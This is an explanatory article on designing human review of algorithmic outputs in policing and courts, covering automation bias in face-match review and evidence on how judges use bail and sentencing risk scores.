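A supervisor who has to approve a face match before an arrest, as Fargo's policy now requires, may catch a mistake or repeat it. Which she does depends partly on her skill and partly on things her employer decides, such as what she sees first, how long she has and whether a colleague checks the same case. Psychologists have tested some of these arrangements, mostly on members of the public. Their percentages won't carry over directly to a police station, but they give a fair idea of which arrangements help.

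### What a match label does to the person checking it

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, showed 376 paid volunteers in Maryland twelve difficult pairs of faces and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", and were told that it came from a computer or from another human. The labels carried no information, because each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest.

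| Label on the pair | One person, correctly called the same | Two people, wrongly called the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

A label could do this in two ways. It might distract people from the faces, or it might lower the amount of resemblance they demand before they say "same". Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of formulas:

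d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of same-person pairs that people get right, and F is the share of different-person pairs that they wrongly call the same. z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means people tell the pairs apart better, and a higher c means they demand more resemblance before calling a pair the same.

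With the "same person" label, z(H) is 0.58 and z(F) is −0.67, so d′ is about 1.3 and c is about 0.05. With the "different people" label, d′ is about 1.4 and c is about 0.27. The difference in d′ is within the margin of error, but the difference in c is not. Volunteers told faces apart about as well with the "same person" label as with the "different people" label, but they needed less resemblance to call two faces a match.

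*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people followed such labels even after being told to ignore them. Telling reviewers to look carefully is therefore unlikely to remove the effect.

Someone who reviews face searches sees only candidates the software has selected, so in effect every pair she compares is already labelled "same person". On Howard's figures, she would catch 75 of every 100 wrong matches, compared with 81 if she didn't know the software's answer. The loss is modest, but it may be larger when the faces are hard to see. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's answer swayed people more when the faces were masked. Blurred security camera images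 might have the same effect, and the software also makes more mistakes on blurred images.

### Judging before seeing the result

One remedy is to hide the software's result until the reviewer has made up her mind. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with criminal cases. They modelled their screens on RisCanvi, a tool that rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there see the rating before they confirm or modify it, and disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

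In the first experiment, 150 laypeople from Spain each read three cases with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in two cases and contradicted them in the last. About half of the participants judged each case before they saw the rating, and the others judged it afterwards.

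In the last case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the wrong rating gave the answer the witness statements supported, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first. The people who judged first then saw the rating and had to confirm or modify it, and only 43.2% of them gave the right answer at this step. In the other group, 34.2% did, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

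Of the 74 people who had judged first, only ten adopted the wrong rating outright, while 32 ended up choosing a "medium" probability of guilt. Some of those 32 had probably been unsure from the start, but the wrong rating seems to have created doubt more often than it convinced people. A review procedure therefore needs a rule for when the reviewer is unsure, because if the arrest can still go ahead, an unsure reviewer does as much harm as one convinced by the wrong rating.

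In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers judged nine cases with clearer evidence. Where the evidence suggested innocence but the system wrongly suggested guilt, people who judged before seeing the system's rating gave defendants an average guilt rating of 18 out of 100. People who saw the system's rating first gave an average of 28. The difference again disappeared once both groups had seen the system's rating. About 31% of those who judged first got all three wrongly rated cases right, as did about 30% of the others.

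Judging first can also reduce accuracy when the system is right. In the first experiment, 63.2% of people who saw the system's correct ratings beforehand judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of people who had not seen them. There was no significant difference in the larger second experiment.

An early judgement is therefore useful mainly if it stays on file and can affect how the case is handled. Suppose a reviewer decides that two pictures show different people, sees that the software calls them a match, and changes her mind. If the system keeps only her final answer, the agency loses what may have been her better judgement. Keeping both answers lets the agency refer the case to someone else when they differ. Agudo and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which a person decides first, the software gives a second opinion, and an auditor or committee looks into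 any disagreement.

Psychologists call a step like this a cognitive forcing function, meaning a prompt or delay that makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several in 2021 by asking people to find and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. As Agudo and colleagues summarise the results, people who answered before they saw wrong advice did better and followed it less than people who saw it first, though the advice influenced every group. Buçinca's participants also liked the most effective designs least, so an agency that chooses a screen by staff preference may well choose a less effective one.

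### Who does the reviewing

People are bad at comparing faces they don't know. Hua and colleagues report that the average person is wrong 20% to 30% of the time on standard tests. A face search makes the task harder because the software fills the list of possible matches with lookalikes.

In 2015, White, Dunn and colleagues tested how well people pick a face from a list of candidates, using software that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants compared a photograph with eight candidates and either picked out the same person or decided that he wasn't there. Students made mistakes on more than half of the lists of adult faces. Passport officers who used the software in their daily work did no better. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, did about 20 percentage points better, but Howard and colleagues put performance on this task at under 70% correct.

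Years of using a system are poor evidence that someone can check its results. The examiners may do better because of their training or because people with a talent for faces become examiners, and the comparison doesn't show which. In either case, an agency can test its reviewers on pictures with known answers and choose those who do well.

Expertise in a subject doesn't prevent automation bias. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both beginners and veterans. The AP cites British research which found that police in London trusted matches from live facial recognition about three times as often as the results justified.

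### How long the reviewer has

Hua and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure on 129 members of the American public. Each person compared 78 pairs of faces, shown for two, five or ten seconds. They gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and then answered again without another look at the faces. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

On average, people were right 65.3% of the time alone and 78.9% of the time with the system's help. The help improved accuracy most when they had only two seconds. But on pairs the system got wrong, its help reduced people's accuracy, relative to working alone, by about 44% with two seconds to look, 45% with five and 31% with ten. The system made only two errors at each time limit, and the differences between time limits were not significant, so this is only a hint that more time protects people from wrong advice.

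Confidence seems to matter too. The system's errors led people to give up a correct answer 33% of the time when they had said their first answer was a guess, compared with 6.7% when they had been certain. If an unsure reviewer is this easy to sway, it is worth asking how sure she is before she sees the system's result, and sending the cases she is unsure about to a colleague.

In the experiment, the system alone was right more often than the people it was helping, because they accepted some of its errors and overruled many of its correct answers. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) explains that for a person and a system to do better together than either does alone, people have to correct the system when it is wrong and defer to it when they are wrong. Volunteers in these studies could do neither reliably. An agency might therefore make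 fewer errors without a reviewer whose only job is to compare faces.

A police reviewer can find out things that are not in the pictures, such as a tattoo, a prison record or an address 300 miles away, and it makes sense for her to spend most of her time on those. When she compares faces, her judgement is more useful if she makes it independently. Hua and colleagues note that researchers who statistically combined independent answers from people and algorithms got better results than either produced alone.

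Some cases take longer to review than others, so an agency can time its reviewers on past cases of different kinds before it sets their workload. Volume targets can quickly undermine this planning. Australia's Robodebt programme sent out automated welfare debt notices between 2016 and 2019. According to the EDPS, staff who were supposed to check the notices often passed them without proper review, partly because managers had set volume targets.

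### What the screen shows

The AP warns against colours and labels that suggest an answer. A red score implies guilt before the reviewer has read anything, and a heading such as "potential fraudster" becomes the starting point for her judgement. The order of a list can also matter, since a reviewer who works alphabetically by town may investigate more people from Amsterdam than from Zoetermeer.

The evidence is mixed on whether explaining the software's result helps reviewers. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Their choices got worse when a wrong recommendation came with a short, easy-to-follow explanation. Other researchers have found that simple explanations make people rely on AI less blindly when the task is hard and they stand to gain from a right answer. A heat map showing which parts of a face the software weighted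 could help a reviewer spot that the software relied on a pair of glasses, or could just make the match look more scientific. An agency should test such a feature on wrong matches before adopting it.

A plain statement of limits is probably more useful. For a face match, the reviewer needs the original picture, the age of the candidate's photograph, the number of other candidates and the system's false match rate at the threshold used. She should not see the percentage score, because it is easily mistaken for the chance of guilt.

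Training should cover the same limits with real examples. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers cases where the system failed, because direct experience of failures during training can reduce automation bias.

### Whether she can say no

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals. Some made decisions alone, and others received recommendations from either an AI system designed to reduce bias or one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the unfair one, according to the EDPS's summary. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had stated those interests.

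Although the finding is about recruiters, it gives a reason to choose a reviewer from outside the investigation. A detective who has only one name for an unsolved burglary has an interest in that name being right, even if nobody has told her to make an arrest.

Small administrative burdens can also discourage disagreement. Poland's job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. Staff could change the result, but their handbook said the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. According to the AP, staff rarely changed the results.

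RisCanvi has a milder version of the same imbalance. Agudo and colleagues report that an official who modifies its rating needs another person's approval. This stops one official from changing a prisoner's risk rating on a whim, but it also makes agreeing with the rating quicker than changing it. An agency can keep the safeguard and remove the imbalance by requiring the same explanation and second signature whether the reviewer accepts the rating or changes it.

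### A second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of wrong matches. If both check every case, the second doesn't know the first's verdict, and their mistakes are unrelated, then 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of wrong matches will get past both.

Now suppose the colleague sees that the first reviewer has approved the match, and so catches only 30% of the errors the first reviewer missed. Then 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of wrong matches get through. The second reviewer has reduced the misses from 20% to 14% instead of to 4%.

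The 30% is invented, but Howard and colleagues give a reason to expect an effect in this direction. A label swayed their volunteers equally whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person, even though more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than computers' ability (8%).

Hiding the first verdict doesn't make two reviewers fully independent, because almost everyone misjudges some faces. Suppose half of the wrong matches are easy to catch and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then catches 80% overall. Both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the easy ones and 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25% of the hard ones, which averages about 6%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Having one reviewer compare the faces and another check the bank records is also a better safeguard than having both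 look at the same blurred still.

Requiring both reviewers to agree also rejects more correct matches. At the rates from Howard's unlabelled pairs, and assuming independent errors, two reviewers would both wrongly confirm an innocent candidate only 3.6% of the time (0.19 × 0.19), but they would both confirm the right man only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). This is acceptable if a rejected match only means that detectives look for other evidence. The rule would be a poor one for a missing-child search, where following a wrong lead does little harm.

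The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that two people judge in parallel where speed and safety matter, and in sequence where there is time for reflection. Arithmetically, parallel review is the better choice for checking an arrest even when there is plenty of time. The two reviewers can discuss the case after both have recorded an answer.

### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system in a particular case, and stop it with a button or a similar procedure.

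Article 14 also requires that the system reach its users in a form that enables them to remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to over-rely on it. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because Fysh and Bindemann's participants followed the labels despite an explicit instruction. Making users aware of the bias is easy and may help somewhat, but the experiments more strongly support changing the order in which people see information.

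The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act doesn't explicitly bar the second person from seeing the first one's verdict, but the word "separately" suggests such a bar. If the second person could see the verdict, the result could be closer to the 14% in the example than to the 4%.

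The two-person rule does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. These are the fields where a wrong match is most likely to get someone detained. Lawmakers may have been thinking of an officer alone at a border post at night, and that concern is fair for a brief stop. It is much less convincing for an arrest warrant, which a detective can usually delay by an hour to get a second check.

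In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, the EU's top court had already said what an individual review should involve. The case concerned the directive on passenger name records, under which airlines send booking data to a national unit. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and with criteria meant to indicate terrorism or serious crime. A person must review each hit by non-automated means before the unit passes it on.

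The judges upheld the directive but read it narrowly, partly because at least five out of six people the software identified in 2018 and 2019 were found on review to be false positives. They required each unit to give its reviewers clear and objective criteria for checking whether a hit concerns someone who may be involved in a serious offence, and whether the software has discriminated. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must give priority to the reviewer's result. The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review, because a reviewer might then be unable to find out why the software had flagged a passenger.

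The five-in-six figure is also mildly encouraging about human review. Officials at these units evidently reject most of what the software sends them, whereas officials using RisCanvi reject almost nothing, possibly because officials can check whether a passenger hit is correct but can't do the same with a risk score. The figure doesn't show how many innocent travellers the reviewers failed to screen out.

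The Dutch data protection authority published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025, after a public consultation. Its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), states that the guidance covers decisions under the EU directive on police data as well as under general privacy law. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the guidance as a set of examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance.

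In its consultation draft, the AP wanted reviewers to know how often the algorithm errs, to be able to correct its data, and to have no fear of punishment for rejecting a result. It also wanted them to be able to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting it. It suggested testing whether staff have enough room for their own judgement by having them make some decisions before the algorithm gives any input. The draft was not a checklist, and an agency could answer most of its questions without changing anything. One part has some legal force in Austria, where a judgment cited by the AP requires an organisation to train and instruct its reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

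### A review screen and procedure

The following procedure is for a face match that could lead to an arrest. It combines the European rules with the arrangements that did best in the experiments. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, so an agency should try it on old cases first.

1. The system sends the case to two reviewers who don't work on the investigation and who have passed a face comparison test. Either of them can stop the arrest.
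2. Each reviewer sees the original picture beside the candidate's photograph and several similar faces. The screen shows no score, ranking or label, and doesn't say which face the software chose.
3. Each records "same person", "different people" or "can't tell" for every face, with a level of confidence. The system saves the answers and the time, and nobody can edit them afterwards.
4. Only then does the screen show the software's result, together with its limits and the list of checks the detective has made, including those that found nothing.
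5. Each reviewer accepts or rejects the match and gives reasons in her own words. The box is the same size for both answers, and neither button is preselected. A reviewer who accepts must name at least one piece of corroboration.
6. If the reviewers disagree, if either can't tell, or if either has changed her mind after seeing the result, there is no arrest for now. A third person reads both sets of reasons and decides whether to close the lead or ask for more evidence.

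The second step includes extra faces because a reviewer who saw only one photograph would know whom the software had picked. The reviewer may still be able to tell if the candidate's picture is the only one from a police file, so all the pictures should have the same format.

Reviewers can easily write poor reasons in the fifth step. If they are allowed to write "consistent with the file" forty times a day, they will soon write nothing else. An acceptable reason for agreeing would be "His bank card paid for petrol two streets from the shop at 21:40, and the burglary was at 22:05." A reason for disagreeing might be "The man in the picture has no scar, and this candidate has had one since 2019." "Strong resemblance" would not be enough to accept a match.

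Other outputs need different versions of this task. A clerk can calculate a release date from the original court papers and then compare it with the software's. A judge could write down a provisional view of a defendant before opening the risk score, though she has legal duties that someone reviewing face matches does not.

A gun alert leaves no time for six steps, but the operator can still watch a few seconds of unlabelled video and say whether she sees a weapon before the system draws a box around it. If officers then detain someone, a colleague who has not heard the alert should watch the same clip while the person is still at the scene.

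## Using a risk score at a bail or detention hearing

A judge can't check a risk score the way a reviewer can check a face match against a bank record or a scar, so she can only decide how much weight to give it. American researchers have measured how judges use these scores, and their results seem to conflict. In one Wisconsin county, seeing the score did not make a judge's decisions measurably more accurate. In a large mid-Atlantic city, most judges who overrode the algorithm did worse than it would have done alone.

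### From nine facts to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) turns nine facts about a person's age, charges and criminal history into three scores. It does not use race or sex. One score rates the risk that the person will miss court, and another rates the risk of a new crime, each on six levels. The third is a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime.

A local formula called the decision-making framework then combines the scores with other information, such as the county's resources, and produces a recommendation. The formula reflects county policy, so two counties could give the same man identical scores but opposite recommendations if one set a lower cut-off. A judge who reads only "cash bail recommended" can't tell how much of that comes from the man's record and how much from the county's policy.

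In Dane County, Wisconsin, the framework recommends either a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or cash bail, which does. Cash bail does not always lead to detention, since some people pay it and go home. Some people with a signature bond stay in jail because immigration officials have asked the jail to hold them.

### What a jailed defendant would have done

Suppose a judge jails 300 of 1,000 defendants and releases 700, of whom 140 commit a new offence. Researchers can count the 140 mistaken releases, but they can't count how many of the 300 she jailed needlessly, because they can't observe what those defendants would have done if released. They call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes they can observe.

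A jailed man would not necessarily have behaved like released men with the same score. The judge may have jailed him for a good reason that the data leave out, such as a threat to a witness, in which case he was more dangerous than they were. But she may also have jailed him because she disliked his manner, which didn't make him any more dangerous.

A randomised trial avoids much of the problem. Suppose a court shows the judge the score in 1,000 randomly chosen cases and hides it in another 1,000 (these numbers are invented too). Without the score, she releases 700 people, of whom 560 stay out of trouble and 140 do not. With it, she releases 680, of whom 548 stay out of trouble and 132 do not.

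Random selection makes the two groups alike, so each should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge released 12 fewer of them when she saw the score, she must have jailed 12 more. The score therefore led to 12 more needless detentions and eight fewer mistaken releases, a net increase of four mistakes. This comparison is possible even though the total number of needless detentions in each group is unknown.

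### The Dane County trial

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to the first randomised trial of the PSA. The data cover 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County. In each case the judge chose between a signature bond and cash bail, and had a 50% chance of receiving the PSA's recommendation. Defendants did not know whether the judge had it. About a quarter of the cases involved new criminal activity, the main outcome in the analysis.

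The judge departed from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Agreement was 5.6 percentage points higher (standard error 2.0) when the judge could see the recommendation, so it influenced some decisions, but most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. When the two differed, the PSA recommendation tended to be harsher than the judge's decision.

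Seeing the recommendation did not measurably improve the judge's decisions. It made no statistically significant difference to needless cash bail, releases followed by a new crime, or the two kinds of error combined. The same held for men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants separately. The judge also did not become better at choosing which recommendations to override.

The recommendation could hardly have improved accuracy much when it influenced so few decisions. If it changed 5.6% of decisions, and 60% of those changes were for the better, accuracy would rise by 0.056 × (0.6 − 0.4), or about 1.1 percentage points. A trial of this size could easily miss that gain, because with about 945 cases in each group, the difference between two rates of around 25% has a standard error of about two points. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a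 small one.

The researchers also asked what would have happened if the PSA had made the decisions alone. The trial had no group in which it did, so they calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even allowing for that uncertainty, the PSA would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did. Letting it decide alone would have made no clear difference to the number of people who committed a new crime after release.

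The comparison then depends on how bad a needless cash bail is relative to a release that ends in a new crime. The judge did clearly better than the PSA if the needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad, a threshold that Blackstone's ratio of ten to one easily exceeds. Below 1.78, the overall result was ambiguous, but the PSA did not do better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

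Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. In every group they examined, it too would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge. Newer models might do better, but the inputs contain little information for them to use.

The trial took place in one county, and its published results are interim ones from about 40% of the enrolled cases. The researchers present them as an illustration of their method. They judged each decision only by what the person would have done on a signature bond. Cash bail therefore counts as the correct decision for someone who would offend either way, even if he pays, goes home and offends.

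A judge who sees the recommendation in half of all cases might learn to guess it in the others, which would make the two groups look more alike. The researchers used only first arrests, partly to make such carry-over between cases less likely.

### Judges who override the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city had built its own tool, which gives each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention only when the new-arrest score is 6, which happened in about 16% of cases. Judges rejected 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

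A judge who releases more people will usually release riskier ones, so lenient and strict judges can't be compared on misconduct alone. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

Selective labels were a problem here too, since that 85% would include people the judge had jailed. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low or medium score. The researchers extrapolated from these judges' cases to estimate what would happen if everyone below a given score were released.

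By this method, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. The defendants the average judge released had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than those the algorithm would have released. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90% and 10% figures in the version that the Review of Economic Studies published in 2025.

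The claim about random release is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. Released defendants had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, and the researchers estimated that releasing everyone would have produced a rate of 14.7%. If both figures are right, the 17% of defendants who stayed in jail would have had a rate of about 9% if released, so the court was jailing people who were safer on average than those it released. But the 14.7% figure is an extrapolation with a standard error of one percentage point, nearly as large as the 1.2-point gap between the two rates.

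The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding on bail, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also relied too much on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

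Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Experience, party and a law degree made no clear difference. The results for individual judges were too imprecise for a court to reliably pick out the best ones and let only them override.

These judges also had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the algorithm's data. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attended. Judges who hear more about a defendant might override the algorithm more wisely, but we can't tell from this study.

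### A simulation with larger gains

The largest estimates of what an algorithm could achieve come from a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe in detail. Kleinberg's team trained a machine learning model on New York City bail cases and simulated letting it choose whom to release. The model could have reduced crime, which here mainly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without more jailing, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime.

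The New York judges struggled most with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. They tended to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor and to jail low-risk defendants whose charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk rather than just the riskiest who remained.

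The researchers used outcomes under more lenient judges to estimate what jailed people would have done if released, then tried several assumptions about people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. In 2024, Rambachan used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's where they made such mistakes improved the results, but whether the algorithm should replace all of their decisions depended on how one weighs crime against jailing.

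### Advice in Virginia and Kentucky

Virginia uses a risk tool at sentencing to find people convicted of drug or property offences who could safely avoid prison. According to *Judging Risk*, a law review article, 46% of the people who qualified for the assessment in 2016 scored as low risk, but judges could still send them to prison.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment from Virginia's risk assessment tool, although judges changed their sentences in response to it. In the 2019 version, they reported that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

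Judges often spared young offenders despite their high scores, probably because courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, as the Washington Informer explains. Judges could have predicted the risk accurately and still thought an 18-year-old deserved less punishment. But they also gave Black defendants longer sentences than the tool's advice would suggest, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, and no legitimate aim explains that difference.

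A policy change in Kentucky let researchers study the effect of recommendations separately from that of risk scores. Kentucky judges already saw the scores, and from June 2011 they also received recommendations, but only in cases below a cut-off score (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023). Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that the underlying predictions had not changed.

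Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the blame judges face for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that she followed the official advice. That would explain why a recommendation affects a judge who learns nothing new from it.

According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, however, the tool did not raise the total number of releases in Kentucky. It also widened racial disparities, because judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. These results are consistent with Albright's, since a recommendation can change decisions in close cases without changing the total number of releases. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who used both states as case studies, concluded that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

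### Why the results differ

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish whether an algorithm predicts better than judges from whether judges decide better with its advice. Kleinberg and colleagues tested the first in a simulation, and the main comparison in the Dane County trial tested the second. Both findings could be right, because even an excellent algorithm changes nothing if judges ignore its advice.

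That doesn't explain why the algorithm alone did worse than the judge in Dane County but better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic city. The cut-off may explain much of it. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues used the cut-off that the county had chosen. In this invented example, 250 of 1,000 defendants would commit a new crime if released:

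| Who decides | People given cash bail | Needless cash bail | Releases followed by a crime | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Algorithm, same number | 250 | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Algorithm, harsher cut-off | 400 | 250 | 100 | 350 |

The algorithm ranks people better than the judge does, but with the harsher cut-off it makes more errors. A county that saw only the last row might discard a good ranking instead of raising the cut-off.

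A more complex algorithm would probably have made little difference. Angelova and colleagues found that the city's simple points system predicted misconduct nearly as well as a machine learning model like the one Kleinberg's team used.

The judges also had different legal aims. The city's bail judges may consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so a worse prediction leads to a worse decision. A sentencing judge in Virginia may also consider what the person deserves, so she can be right to depart from the score even when doing so leads to more crime.

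The evidence also varies in strength. Dane County's comparison of decisions with and without the recommendation used random assignment, while the larger effects elsewhere depend on estimates of what jailed people would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in jailing and reoffending where agencies used risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

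Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the tools have modest effects at most, and they see no sign that judges rely too heavily on them. Nearly all of the good studies are American, so a court elsewhere should test how its own judges use the tools before assuming the same.

### When to show the score

A court could put the risk score in every file, which would treat defendants alike and let both sides argue about the score. But the score may not help judges, and Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the cases in which it would. The best rule they found showed judges the recommendation only when the scores for missing court and for committing a new crime were relatively high and the violence flag was on.

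Compared with never showing the recommendation, this rule reduced the error rate by 0.01, or about one case in 100. A similar rule for when the judge should follow the recommendation produced a gain of 0.004. Neither gain is large enough to justify a complicated system, especially since both are estimates from interim data.

When the judge sees the score may matter more. If she records a provisional decision before she opens it, as a reviewer of face matches should, the court can later see which decisions the score changed. The court can then check whether the people she released because of the score came back to court. It can't fully check whether the people she jailed because of the score would have come back, so it should ask her to explain those decisions in more detail.

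### Probabilities or labels

A label such as "high risk" does not show the probability of rearrest or the cut-off used to assign the label. A court could give the judge a sentence like this instead: "Of 100 people with this score whom this court released, 78 were not arrested again before trial." These figures are invented, but a court can calculate real ones from its own records. The sentence should specify that the figures cover only released people, because these records also have the selective labels problem, meaning they cannot show whether detained people would have been arrested again if released.

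In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff where the recommendation switched from release to detain. People just on either side of that cutoff have nearly the same score, so some of them probably went to jail because of where it was set.

Kentucky's experience is the best argument for keeping a recommendation. If a judge is afraid to release a low-risk man, official advice to release him may reassure her more than a probability of 12%. Probabilities also need regular calibration checks, and the Dutch tool OXREC gave wrong numbers for years without anyone noticing. A sensible compromise would be to show the judge the probability whenever she sees a score, and add a recommendation only when it favours release.

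### Reasons for overrides

A court can require judges to give written reasons when their decision is harsher than the algorithm's recommendation, when it is more lenient, or in both cases. Requiring reasons in both cases treats the two kinds of disagreement equally and creates a record of what judges know that isn't in the algorithm's data. But it also makes agreeing with the algorithm the quickest choice, even when the recommendation is jail.

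Judges already have a reason to be cautious about release. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before their own elections. Afterwards their decisions returned to normal, and misconduct rates had changed little. Requiring judges to explain leniency on a form would add to that pressure.

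Most overrides can also involve the type of recommendation with the lower override rate. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges rejected only 12% of recommendations to release, but the algorithm recommended release about five times as often as detention. As a result, roughly 3,800 people received a harsher decision than the algorithm recommended, compared with about 3,300 who received a more lenient one. A court that asked for reasons only when judges rejected a recommendation to detain would get no explanation for the harsher decisions, which were the larger group.

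The best rule would probably require individual reasons for every detention, whether or not the algorithm recommended it. European human rights law already requires this, and writing "high score" would not satisfy it. When a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice, ticking a box would be enough to let researchers count such cases. The court should then compare the reasons across racial groups, since Kentucky's judges applied lenient advice unequally.

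Reasons can also expose mistakes in the data. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted simple formulas to the decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions did not fit any good formula. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these decisions, and every one involved a data error, a charge from outside the county or a case detail missing from the database.

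### Scores that can only support release

A court could let a low score support release but never let a high score support detention. This would fit the rule that detention requires facts about the individual. The court could still use recommendations where they seem to do some good, as in Kentucky's marginal cases, but it could not jail anyone on the basis of harsh recommendations like the PSA's in Dane County.

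Immigration detention shows what can happen when a tool can recommend detention. After ICE's tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain, according to *Risk Assessment as Policy*. Supervisors largely offset that increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release. If the tool had been able to support only release, it could not have recommended detaining anyone after the same edit.

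A judge can draw conclusions from a missing score. If the mid-Atlantic city had hidden only its recommendations to detain, the judge could have inferred from a missing score that the defendant was in the riskiest 16%. The court could instead show only the lowest scores, the roughly 25% that led to a recommendation of unconditional release. Scores would then be missing in the other 75% of cases, and the chance that a missing score hid a recommendation to detain would be 16/75, or about 21%, which is not much higher than the 16% for defendants in general.

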